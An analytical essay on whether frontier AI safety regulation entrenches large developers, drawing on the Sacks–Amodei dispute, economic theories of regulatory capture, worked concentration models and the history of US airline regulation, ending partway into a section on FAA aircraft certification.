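# Does regulating frontier AI entrench large firms? Industry concentration, regulatory capture and the evidence from other technologies

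## The dispute over AI safety rules and the terms it uses

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. Since 2023 lawmakers in the United States and Europe have proposed, and in some cases passed, rules meant to keep such models from doing serious harm. Critics say that these rules protect the largest developers, which can afford to comply and have enough access to government to influence the text. Others expect the same companies to use that access to keep the rules weak. Both groups call what they fear "regulatory capture", which makes the argument harder to follow.

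### The exchange of August 2026

David Sacks, an investor and formerly the Trump White House's lead adviser on AI, co-hosts a podcast called *All-In*. In August 2026 a guest, the investor Gavin Baker, repeated a rumour that Dario Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic flatly denied the rumour. Sacks called the idea hubristic and repeated an accusation he had been making since at least October 2025, that Anthropic's strategy is regulatory capture. Kahn (2026) summarises the accusation in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* as the claim that Anthropic plays on fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, and so rids itself of start-ups and open-source rivals.

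Amodei answered on 15 August in a long post on X. He wrote that people in Silicon Valley use the shorthand "regulation = regulatory capture = concentration of power", while many people elsewhere think regulation restrains companies and helps ordinary people. Amodei accepted neither view and wrote that the effect "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. Anthropic supported SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which has a $500 million threshold that he described as completely exempting companies below it. The federal testing that Anthropic favours would put frontier models through harder tests than models behind the frontier. Anthropic would also like any limit on the pace of AI development to apply to the very best models but not to developers who are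 catching up.

Amodei is a chief executive describing his own company's proposals, and he left some out. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July he had also called for tighter controls on chips and on distillation, the practice of training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation is a cheap way to catch up, so controlling it burdens followers more than leaders, whatever the security case for doing so. Exemptions also help challengers only until they reach the frontier, which is when they start to threaten the firms already there.

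Sacks replied that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the office that issues driving licences in many US states and is known for long waits. He predicted long queues of models awaiting approval and a handicap for the United States against China. This complaint differs from the one about capture, because a queue that holds up every American developer also holds up Anthropic. A company would have little reason to seek such a delay unless it hurt rivals more. It might, since a four-month review is a greater threat to a start-up with six months of cash than to a company with billions in revenue. Whether it would depends on the particular rule and firms, which is roughly what Amodei had said.

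Kahn, who edits *Fortune*'s AI coverage, sided with Amodei here. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they must obey food-safety and labour rules that big chains probably find easier to comply with. This shows that a closely regulated trade can stay competitive, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because many people can raise the money to open a restaurant and almost nobody can pay for a frontier training run. Car-making is a closer comparison. It is somewhat concentrated, and Kahn does not think that regulation is the main reason, but he gives no argument for this view.

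### Where the charge began

Critics first made the charge against OpenAI. In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. Senator Lindsey Graham asked him whether the government should license the tools that OpenAI builds, and Altman answered, "Yes. We've been calling for this" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). When Senator John Kennedy pressed for specifics, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also proposed safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, and audits by independent experts.

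Altman anticipated this objection. He told the senators that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that a rule his company could handle but a smaller one could not would itself be a danger. He suggested two ways to set the threshold for requiring a licence. The easier was the amount of compute, or computing work, used to train a model. He preferred a list of capabilities, such as the ability to help create novel biological agents, because he thought it more accurate. A compute threshold would exempt most small firms because compute is expensive, but a capability threshold would also cover a start-up that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

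The other witnesses also did not divide as the capture story would predict. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who did not represent a frontier company, wanted a safety review modelled on the one for medicines. He also warned of rules that accomplish nothing while "we just keep out the little players". Christina Montgomery of IBM, then a far larger company than OpenAI, told Graham that she did not think Congress should create a new agency.

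Several investors and advocates of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) took Altman's testimony as a request for protection. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen replied in June 2023 with an essay that compared the campaign for AI rules to Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they believed it was ruining the country, and bootleggers stood to grow rich from illegal sales (Fortune, 2023). Andreessen thought that the sincere campaigners for AI rules were the Baptists and would be disappointed. He wrote that the bootleggers get "regulatory capture, insulation from competition, the formation of a cartel" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023).

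According to a later report in Fortune (2023), Bill Gurley, another venture investor, said that September that incumbents were disparaging open source in meetings with government because they knew it was their biggest threat. In a post that Futurism quotes, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of "massive corporate lobbying" and of trying to capture the regulation of the whole industry.

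These critics had interests of their own. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, and Meta was then giving away the weights of its models. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) questions the sincerity of some corporate talk about regulatory capture, and its examples include Andreessen, LeCun and the hearing at which Altman spoke. The critics may still be right, but their accusations alone are weak evidence of capture.

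By 2025 White House officials were making the charge. In Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush their future competitors (Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). When Amodei wrote an op-ed against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* treated even that as an attempt to reduce competition. In October Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. In March 2026 Sacks said Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" in which companies go to Washington before they release a model or sell AI chips abroad. According to the conservative site MRC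 Free Speech America (2026), he allowed that Anthropic's reasons might be ideological.

The proposals of July 2026 revived the worry in a milder form. Hassabis suggested an industry-funded standards body, under federal oversight, that would test models before release. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become binding. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. Yet in the same month Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting open-weight models, which Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang had promoted. Signing a letter takes little effort, so this is only weak evidence against the theory that the leading firms want those models gone.

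### The opposite worry

A company that has influence with a senator can ask for less regulation as easily as for more. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2023 hearing, warned the companies' representatives that if Congress created an agency without money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them". On this view, industry influence is likely to result in a law with large exemptions, an agency with few staff, or no law at all. Most of the policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 worried about weak or absent rules, and only a few mentioned companies using regulation against competitors.

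Some opponents of central regulation also doubt Andreessen's argument that incumbents seek regulation to keep out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a single government regulator for AI, but observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades. It gives more weight to the risk that other groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, such as lawyers, schools and the healthcare industry, could press a central regulator to hold the technology back. Supporters of regulation can also be wary of the large AI companies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, rejects President Trump's position that AI needs no regulation but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI either.

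### Measuring concentration

An incumbent is a firm already established in a market, and an entrant is a firm trying to come into it. Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of the market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI: take each firm's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, then

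HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

Suppose a new rule costs the smallest firm more than the firm earns, so it closes and its customers go to the largest firm. The shares become 50, 30 and 20, and the index rises to 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If the same customers had gone to the firm with 20 per cent, the index would have risen only to 3,400. The effect of a rule on concentration therefore depends on which firms gain the customers as well as which firms leave. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

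A barrier to entry is a cost or legal obstacle that keeps new firms out of a market, such as the price of the chips for a large training run or a licence that a regulator can refuse. Compliance cost is what a firm spends, or loses through delay, to meet a rule. It includes the salaries of a safety team and the months in Sacks's queue. A size threshold is a level of revenue, staff, assets or training compute below which a rule does not apply. Laws that use compute count the total FLOP, or arithmetic operations, in the whole training run.

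Few firms produce frontier AI, with or without rules. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that in August 2025 Sacks counted five major American companies competing on frontier models and took this as good news because no single model dominated. Five firms with equal shares give an HHI of 5 × 20² = 2,000, the lowest score five firms can have. A market of those five alone would therefore count as highly concentrated even at its most competitive, though Chinese and open-weight models lower the figure to the extent that customers will accept them as substitutes. Amodei thinks AI tends to concentrate power, which he attributes to the rewards of scale in training rather than to regulation. Because few firms would produce frontier AI anyway, a fair test of any rule is whether it made the market more concentrated than it would otherwise have been.

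### What counts as capture

Definitions of capture vary widely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a broad one from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó that defines capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. Read literally, this covers nearly every law that anyone has lobbied for, including good ones. Wei and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires both a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and industry influence that caused it.

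Capture requires both parts. If developers talk Congress into a testing law that benefits the public, there is no capture, even if the developers profit from it. If an agency writes a bad rule out of ignorance, without industry influence, that is a different kind of failure. Neither part concerns motive, so Sacks's allowance that Anthropic may be acting from conviction does not clear the company, and a purely selfish lobbyist who pushes for a good rule is not engaged in capture. "The public interest" is the hardest term to apply. Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave 14 different goals for AI regulation, and two people who disagree about the goals may well disagree about whether a given law is captured.

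Capture on this definition can take two forms. In entry-barring capture, incumbents obtain rules that keep competitors out. An example would be a licence with a year-long review that the leading developers helped to design and that does nothing for safety. The economist George Stigler made this form famous in 1971, and it is the one that Andreessen, LeCun and Sacks have in mind. In corrosive capture, a term of the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, industry weakens rules or their enforcement. This would occur if lobbyists got the mandatory tests in a useful bill made voluntary. One law can suffer from both, as in Marcus's warning about rules that stop no harm and still shut out small firms.

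Whether a rule concentrates a market is a separate question from whether industry captured it. If a legislature requires a month of outside testing for every new model, over every developer's objections, and two small developers leave the market because they cannot absorb the delay, the HHI rises without any capture. The legislature may even have judged correctly that the added safety was worth the loss of two competitors. If twenty developers, large and small, instead persuade the legislature to drop a test that would have protected the public, that is capture, even though market shares stay the same. The two questions also need different evidence. Entry, exit and market shares before and after a rule are evidence about concentration, provided that something else did not change them. Showing capture requires knowing who asked for what, whether they got it, and whether the public was worse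 off as a result.

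## How a safety rule can help or hurt large firms

Obeying a safety rule costs a company money, but the company may still want the rule. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that companies often ask for regulation because the state can do things for them that they cannot do for themselves. He wrote that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

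### Why an industry would ask for regulation

Federal quotas on imported petroleum were costing Americans $5 billion a year or more in higher prices. Stigler asked why refiners with enough influence to get the quotas had not taken cash from the Treasury instead. He answered that they would have had to share the cash with every new refiner it attracted, while a limit on entry or output keeps the gain for existing firms. From this he hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

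Legislators agree to such rules because the people who lose from them barely notice. The $5 billion cost came to roughly $25 for each American, too little to make studying import policy worthwhile. The refiners had a strong incentive to study it, and they could reward politicians with votes and campaign money.

Stigler's most detailed evidence concerned the weight limits that every state had placed on trucks by the early 1930s. The railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks and wanted the limits low. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail journey was longer (trucks threatened long hauls less) and where the roads were better. Together the three factors accounted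 for about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. Road quality fits his thesis less neatly than the other two, because heavy trucks break up weak roads, so the limits the railways influenced also had a legitimate public purpose.

According to the same essay, the largest firms do not get everything they want, partly because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Even a small firm has a vote and a congressman. When the government allocated the oil quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8 per cent.

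Sam Peltzman formally modeled this kind of compromise in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). His regulator sets a price to win as much political support as possible. A higher price gains support from producers but loses it among customers. Near the monopoly price, a further increase adds almost nothing to profits but still angers customers, so the regulator sets the price below that level. Near the competitive price, a small increase costs customers little but raises profits considerably, so the regulator sets the price some way above that level. The industry and other groups each get part of what they want, in proportion to the support they can offer or withhold.

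*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports that Peltzman later interpreted Stigler's view less absolutely. He pointed out that rules that do good on balance can still weaken competition. His examples were the proof American regulators require for new medicines and the 2010 bank rules, both of which established firms can afford to meet more easily than small ones.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and rivals' costs

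Andreessen took the terms "bootleggers" and "Baptists" from the economist Bruce Yandle. In 1976 Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected companies to support him as he taught regulators some economics. But in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalled that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and occasionally feared he would succeed in getting rid of them.

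Yandle's example was the laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. The Baptists and the bootleggers like these laws, and so do regulators, because a simple rule that treats everyone alike is easy to enforce and leaves few decisions to get wrong. A regulator who wants to keep the job simple will also prefer one set of paperwork for all companies, so a company with twenty staff has to fill in the same forms as one with twenty thousand.

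Yandle called his own theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. The theory explains how an odd coalition can get a law passed, but it does not show whether the law is good, because bootleggers profit from Sunday closing whether or not it reduces drunkenness.

In the same year, Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* how a company gains when its competitors' costs go up. They compared this with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. The profits from predatory pricing come later and are uncertain, whereas higher costs for rivals benefit the large firm at once, even if no rival closes, because the rivals produce less and the price rises.

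Salop and Scheffman modeled a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The dominant firm gains if a rule raises the price at which it can sell its present output by more than it raises the firm's average cost. Suppose a rule adds $10 to the cost of each unit the small firms make and $2 to the dominant firm's. If the small firms' supply and the customers' demand are equally sensitive to price, the market price rises by $5, and the dominant firm makes $3 more per unit. A mandatory product standard can cost the dominant firm even less, because the firm may already meet it. In Yandle's medieval example, London's weavers obtained a clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth in the kingdom to have the same dimensions as London's.

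The gain depends on customers lacking alternatives. If they would stop buying at the slightest price increase, the dominant firm cannot raise its price and just pays its $2. So a US rule that burdened small American developers would do little for the large ones if customers could switch to Chinese models the rule did not cover.

### Fixed costs and the number of firms

The $10 in that example is a variable cost, which a firm pays on every unit. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, note that the early theory dealt mainly with variable costs. Much of the cost of an AI safety rule, however, is fixed. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities costs about the same whether a thousand people or a hundred million will use it. A fixed cost gives a firm no reason to change its price while it stays in business, but it can make staying in business unprofitable.

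The textbook model of competition in quantities, which goes back to Augustin Cournot in 1838, shows how this works. Let the market price be a − bQ, where Q is the total quantity sold, and let each of n identical firms pay c for each unit and a fixed cost F. When every firm chooses its most profitable quantity given what the others produce, each one earns

profit = S / (n + 1)² − F, where S = (a − c)² / b.

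S measures the size of the market. New firms enter as long as the profit is positive, so entry stops near

n = √(S/F) − 1,

rounded down to a whole number. Take an invented market with S = $108 billion and F = $1 billion. The formula gives 9.4, so nine firms fit. Each earns $1.08 billion before its fixed cost and $80 million after it. A tenth entrant would bring everyone's earnings down to $893 million, less than the fixed cost, so it stays out. Now add a compliance cost to each firm's fixed cost. As the firms are identical, the HHI is 10,000 divided by their number.

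| Compliance cost per firm | Firms that fit | HHI | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1,111 | $80 million |
| $10 million | 9 | 1,111 | $70 million |
| $100 million | 8 | 1,250 | $233 million |
| $1 billion | 6 | 1,667 | $204 million |

A compliance cost of $10 million lowers each firm's profit by $10 million and changes nothing else. Fixed costs have to rise a great deal to reduce the number of firms, n, because n + 1 is inversely proportional to the square root of the fixed cost, F. Halving n + 1 requires four times the fixed cost. Even a rule that doubles each firm's fixed cost leaves six firms and an HHI below 1,800, the level above which the US agencies call a market highly concentrated. Whether a compliance cost matters therefore depends on its size relative to what a firm must spend anyway, and a frontier developer must spend a very large amount on training.

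The profit column is less reassuring. Under the $100 million rule, one firm leaves, the price rises, and each of the remaining eight earns nearly three times as much as before, even after paying for compliance. A firm in this market would therefore oppose the $10 million rule but might well welcome the $100 million one. Profits jump partly because the number of firms has to be a whole number. If the nine firms had started with higher profits, the same rule might have driven none of them out and left them all worse off. Still, the example shows that firms could rationally lobby for a burden on themselves, even if the rule gives them no exemption or special treatment.

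Real firms are not identical. The weakest firm leaves first, and if its customers go to the market leader, concentration rises by more than the table suggests. The model also omits delay. Suppose an AI system stays competitive for twelve months and a regulator takes four of those months to review it. If the lost sales never come back, S falls by a third, to $72 billion, and the market has room for only seven firms, even with no spending on compliance. Finally, the model assumes the same compliance cost for every firm, whereas many actual rules exempt small ones.

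### Rules that help smaller firms

An exemption for small firms reverses Salop and Scheffman's argument. If only the largest firms pay for compliance, small firms gain from any resulting rise in the market price. Lighter enforcement can also help small firms. *How Large and Small Plants Fare Under Environmental Regulation* points out that large factories may comply more efficiently, but small ones could still have the advantage if inspectors visit them less often.

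A rule that exempts small firms can become a problem when they grow. Suppose a rule applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and costs each of them $10 million a year, and that a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar it takes in. A company that crosses the threshold needs another $50 million of revenue to restore its earlier profit, which a growing company will hardly notice. If compliance costs $100 million a year, it needs another $500 million, and it may prefer to stay small or sell itself to a larger firm.

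A threshold can also become outdated. Dean Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a line drawn at today's frontier will cover many more models as the technology advances, including those of small firms that may be unable to comply. He would rather regulate the companies at the frontier than particular models. He also acknowledges that several thresholds written before "reasoning" models arrived would have missed them, because those models owe much of their ability to later stages of training.

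Safety rules can also help newcomers by making them easier to trust. Suppose a hospital values a reliable diagnostic system at $1 million and expects a bad failure to cost $5 million. It estimates the chance of failure at 1 per cent for a well-known supplier and 15 per cent for an unknown one. After allowing for the risk, the well-known supplier's system is worth $950,000 to the hospital and the newcomer's is worth $250,000, so the newcomer has to charge $700,000 less even if its product is just as good. If a regulator's test persuades the hospital that the newcomer's true risk is 2 per cent, the gap shrinks to $50,000. The well-known firm gains much less from the test because the hospital already trusted it. This works only if the test separates good systems from bad ones and the newcomer can pay for it before making any sales.

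Ball proposes a voluntary scheme for AI. Developers could have a private body, licensed by the government, certify their safety practices, and in return courts could not hold them liable for what customers did with their models. Because certification would be optional, small developers could avoid its cost. But those that could not afford it would still face a legal risk that certified competitors did not, and large customers might therefore prefer the certified firms.

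Some rules require incumbents to share what they have. A telephone company with 1% of subscribers has little to offer if its customers can call only each other. If the law makes the dominant company connect the newcomer's calls, the newcomer can offer the whole network from its first day. Incumbents have strong reasons to resist. *Exclusion and Antitrust* describes a 1983 case in which a court found AT&T liable for raising the costs of companies trying to enter long-distance service. In AI, the closest equivalent may be a duty to publish safety methods. A small developer could then reduce its compliance costs by copying tests that a large one had spent millions to invent.

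### What the regulator does not know

Stigler treated regulation as something an industry buys from politicians. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, distinguished the politicians from the agency that works for them. Congress wants a job done cheaply but does not know the firm's costs. The agency can sometimes learn those costs, and the firm would like it not to tell Congress.

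Suppose Congress pays a firm a fixed $50 million for work because it believes the work may cost that much, but the firm can do it for $20 million. The firm keeps the other $30 million only as long as Congress doesn't know the true cost, so it would give up to $30 million, in future jobs for officials or other favours, for the agency's silence. If Congress instead reimburses whatever the firm spends, the firm gains nothing by hiding its costs, but it also has no reason to reduce them. Economists call this kind of contract a low-powered incentive, and Laffont and Tirole found that the threat of capture pushes governments towards it. More generally, the remedy for capture is to reduce what the industry stands to gain or lose from the agency's decisions.

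They also found that an interest group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, meaning regulation that leaves Congress knowing much less than the industry. A firm can keep an awkward fact hidden if the agency says nothing, but a group that wants the fact known needs the agency to report it. For AI safety, this points more to corrosive capture than to capture that bars entry. A developer knows far more than any official about how its models behave, and it can weaken a rule by keeping the agency poorly informed.

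Dependence on a company's information does not by itself prove capture, however. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, summarise the political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument that an honest regulator of a complicated industry has to rely on what the industry tells it. Its decisions will then tend to look favourable to the industry, but they may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation at all.

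### When support for a rule is evidence of capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss think that scholars and journalists have diagnosed capture far too freely. They say that anyone who alleges it must state what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could refute, and show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. The accuser must also provide evidence that the industry sought this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

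Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture is stricter than Wei and colleagues' because it requires intent, with firms acting "actively and knowingly". A company that secured a harmful rule it sincerely but wrongly believed in would meet Wei and colleagues' definition but not Carpenter and Moss's. Carpenter and Moss accept that their stricter test will miss some real cases, and they consider false accusations the more common problem.

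Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests judging the public interest by the statute, so that capture occurs when special interests pull policy away from what the legislature intended. This test works when an agency fails to enforce a law, but it doesn't help when critics accuse industry of capturing the law itself, as they do with AI bills.

Evidence that a firm benefited from a rule, or had a motive to seek it, is not enough to show regulatory capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, which limited competition for existing stations. Later writers saw the decision as a favour to those stations, but Moss and Jonathan Decker examined the records and found essentially no evidence that broadcasters had exerted improper influence. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision because it kept costs down and protected the quality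 of reception.

Firms' silence about a rule can also be misleading evidence that the rule benefits them. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi observed that large firms that had already met a federal standard on cotton dust no longer asked to change it, and he presumed that they valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the firms might also have stayed silent because the public supported the standard, or because everyone knew how hard it is to change American law.

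Lancieri and Zingales propose a "screaming test", a version of the inference that Carpenter and Moss distrust. They argue that a rule that works to protect consumers must hurt the industry a little, so if the industry does not complain, the rule is probably useless or favours incumbents. One can measure complaints by counting the industry's comments, lobbying money and campaign donations. The test is useful for spotting ineffective rules, but it wrongly assumes that every good rule hurts the industry. Airlines have reason to support safety rules that help passengers trust aircraft. A company that already runs certain tests loses little when they become mandatory, and may prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones. Before firmly diagnosing capture, Lancieri and Zingales also require a theory of why it would occur in that industry, a policy that harmed the public and helped the interest group,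 and a mechanism, such as jobs for former officials, that was clearly at work.

A leading firm's support for a rule is stronger evidence of capture if leading firms rarely support uncaptured rules. Suppose that industry has captured 20 of every 100 rules, and that leading firms back 90 per cent of the captured rules and half of the others. They then back 18 captured rules and 40 uncaptured ones, and learning that a leading firm supports a rule raises the probability of capture only from 20 to 31 per cent. If leading firms backed just one in ten of the uncaptured rules, the probability would rise to 69 per cent. Sacks and Andreessen argue as though leading firms rarely back uncaptured rules, which may be true, but they have not shown it.

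A captured safety rule can still be worth keeping. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong if the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one, and weak if the rule still does more good than harm. Suppose a testing law prevents $500 million of damage a year and costs $200 million, and lobbyists insert a clause that wastes another $100 million. The law still has a net benefit of $200 million a year. Repeal would make sense only if the clause wasted more than $300 million a year and the legislature could not remove it.

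Better evidence of regulatory capture comes from how an incumbent lobbies when a bill has competing drafts. Suppose two drafts would prevent harm equally well, but only one exempts small developers. A company that wants protection from competitors has a strong reason to fight the exemption, while one that wants safety or a single national rule does not. If the company lobbies against the exemption and it is then removed, that is evidence both that the company sought protection and that its lobbying changed the bill.

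## Aviation: licences to fly routes, safety certificates and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two federal agencies used to regulate American airlines. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which airline could fly which route and what it could charge. It kept competitors out for forty years, until Congress took those powers away. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still decides whether aircraft are safe, and its worst recent failure was that it checked an established manufacturer too lightly. Both agencies come up in the argument over AI. Columnist Erick Erickson's *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) opens with the CAB as a warning, while Anthropic has proposed rules modelled on the FAA's.

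### How the CAB kept new airlines out

The CAB used entry licensing, in which a regulator decides how many or which firms may serve a market. Michael Levine, a former CAB lawyer, wanted its controls on routes and fares abolished. In *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?* (1976), he wrote that the airlines lobbied for such an agency for a couple of years and that a lawyer for their trade association drafted the 1938 law. Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, agree that the industry obtained a protective system, but add that Depression-era policymakers feared "destructive competition" and wanted strong airlines for national defence.

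Sixteen "trunk" airlines, which flew the main long-distance routes, automatically kept the routes they had in 1938. Anyone else had to prove that "public convenience and necessity" required a new service. According to *Airline Deregulation* (Ascik, 1978), 79 airlines had applied for trunk certificates since 1950, often to offer lower fares, and the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) had granted none. Air travel had grown more than 240-fold since 1938. The CAB did license smaller airlines, but mostly for feeder routes that did not compete with the trunks, and in 1978 they still had less than 10 per cent of traffic.

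Levine describes how World Airways, a charter company, applied in 1966 to fly from coast to coast for $79. The CAB gave the application low priority because other airlines already served the route, then dismissed it under a rule that made applications moot if they were not heard within three years. World later applied again at $89, when the regular fare was $174. While at the CAB, Levine had calculated that World would earn 30 to 40 per cent on its investment even with a quarter to a third of its seats empty.

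The CAB also protected the trunk airlines from each other. A trunk airline that wanted to add a route had to show that doing so would not harm the airline already flying it. In 1958 a single airline carried at least 90 per cent of the passengers on 23 of the 100 largest routes, and two airlines together did so on another 57.

The CAB did not control flights within a single state, so fares on those flights can be compared with CAB fares. In January 1976 a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost $22.50 at the California fare and $44 at the CAB's fare. The CAB's fare from Dallas to San Antonio was $37, while Southwest, which then flew only inside Texas, charged $25 in business hours and $15 on nights and weekends.

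These were short, busy routes, so they may not show what fares would have been elsewhere. In a debate published as *Competition in the Airlines* (Kennedy, Casey and colleagues, 1977), Albert Casey, the president of American Airlines, also objected that the local airlines served no food. But he put the cost of food at about $4 a passenger, much less than the $21.50 fare gap on the Los Angeles route.

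Congress's audit office, the GAO, made a more careful comparison in *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* (1977). It estimated what the trunk airlines would have needed to charge if they had run their aircraft as efficiently as less regulated airlines did. Between 1969 and 1974 actual fares were 22 to 52 per cent above the estimates, depending on the year, which cost passengers $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion annually. The lower fares would have meant fuller planes and, on some routes, fewer flights.

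High fares did not bring the airlines high profits. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, argued that regulation had raised costs as much as fares. Airlines that could not compete on price added flights, bought the newest aircraft and served better meals. Over twelve years, California's local airlines filled 71 per cent of their seats, while the trunk airlines filled only 59 per cent of their coach seats. John Robson, a former CAB chairman, told Casey that, according to American's in-flight magazine, the industry had earned the 12 per cent return allowed by the CAB in only one year out of 25. Low profits are therefore poor evidence against capture, because a licence can keep rivals out even when the firms that hold it spend the gain competing with each other.

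Established airlines still wanted to keep the system. In the 1977 debate, the head of American Airlines and the head of Allegheny, the largest regional airline, opposed the reform bill, while the head of Southwest supported it. The industry had sought the barrier, the CAB had used it to turn away cheaper competitors, and passengers had paid more as a result. This is capture that bars entry, even by Carpenter and Moss's strict definition, although officials' own fear of destructive competition probably explains some of the refusals.

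### Airlines after 1978

In 1976 Levine thought Congress was unlikely to end the CAB's controls, because airlines, aircraft makers and regulators all had too much to lose. Two years later Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act. Senator Edward Kennedy's 1975 hearings had drawn attention to the cost of the system, and two successive CAB chairmen, Robson and the economist Alfred Kahn, had begun to loosen it. In *Revisionism Revised?* (1981), Levine concluded that deregulation supported a modified version of the older theory that governments regulate in the public interest. Stigler's theory explains the 1938 law better than it explains the repeal.

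By 1984, 47 new airlines had joined the 23 established ones, so the licences had been holding back entry. But 48 airlines left the industry between 1984 and 1987, and of the newcomers that had begun interstate service by 1984, only Southwest and America West had survived three decades later.

The effect on fares is harder to measure. Adjusted for inflation, the average fare per mile fell by 2.0 per cent a year in the decade after 1978, but it had fallen by 2.1 per cent a year in the decade before. Borenstein and Rose also compared fares in 2011 with the CAB's old formula, updated for changes in costs. Actual fares were 26 per cent lower, saving passengers about $31 billion that year. But the formula assumed that planes were 55 per cent full, and in 2011 they were 83 per cent full. Correcting for this would lower the formula's fares by 27 per cent and eliminate the gain. The correction is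 fair only if planes would also have filled up under regulation. That is doubtful, because the CAB's fares had encouraged airlines to fly them half empty. Borenstein and Rose conclude that there is "little reason to second-guess airline deregulation".

On the average route, the HHI fell from about 5,500 in 1980 to 4,100 in 1986. It then rose as airlines merged under lenient government policy and built hubs that a single airline dominated. Between 2008 and 2011 it averaged about 4,600. In a further round of mergers, Delta combined with Northwest, United with Continental, Southwest with AirTran and, in 2013, American with US Airways. The four merged airlines then had about 80 per cent of domestic traffic, compared with 46 per cent for the three largest airlines in early 1978.

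In 1977, Allegheny's president warned that the reform would concentrate the industry in a few carriers. That happened nationally, contrary to Levine's prediction of many more airlines across the country but few on each route. But passengers can choose only among the airlines that fly where they are going, and the average route had more competition in 2011 than in 1980. Removing the licences let competitors in, but preventing them from combining afterwards required merger control.

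### Certifying an airliner

Deregulation did not change the FAA's safety rules. The FAA uses pre-market approval, which means each product must pass its review before being sold. It does not consider whether the market needs another manufacturer.

The review of a new airliner starts with an agreement on which safety standards the design must meet. If the design has a feature that no standard covers, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show that the design meets each standard, by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. It builds test aircraft and does the calculations and tests, and engineers acting for the FAA check the results. FAA pilots also fly the aircraft. When the design meets every standard, the FAA issues a type certificate. The factory and each finished aircraft need separate approvals. For a new type, the process usually takes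 five to nine years, most of which overlaps with development.

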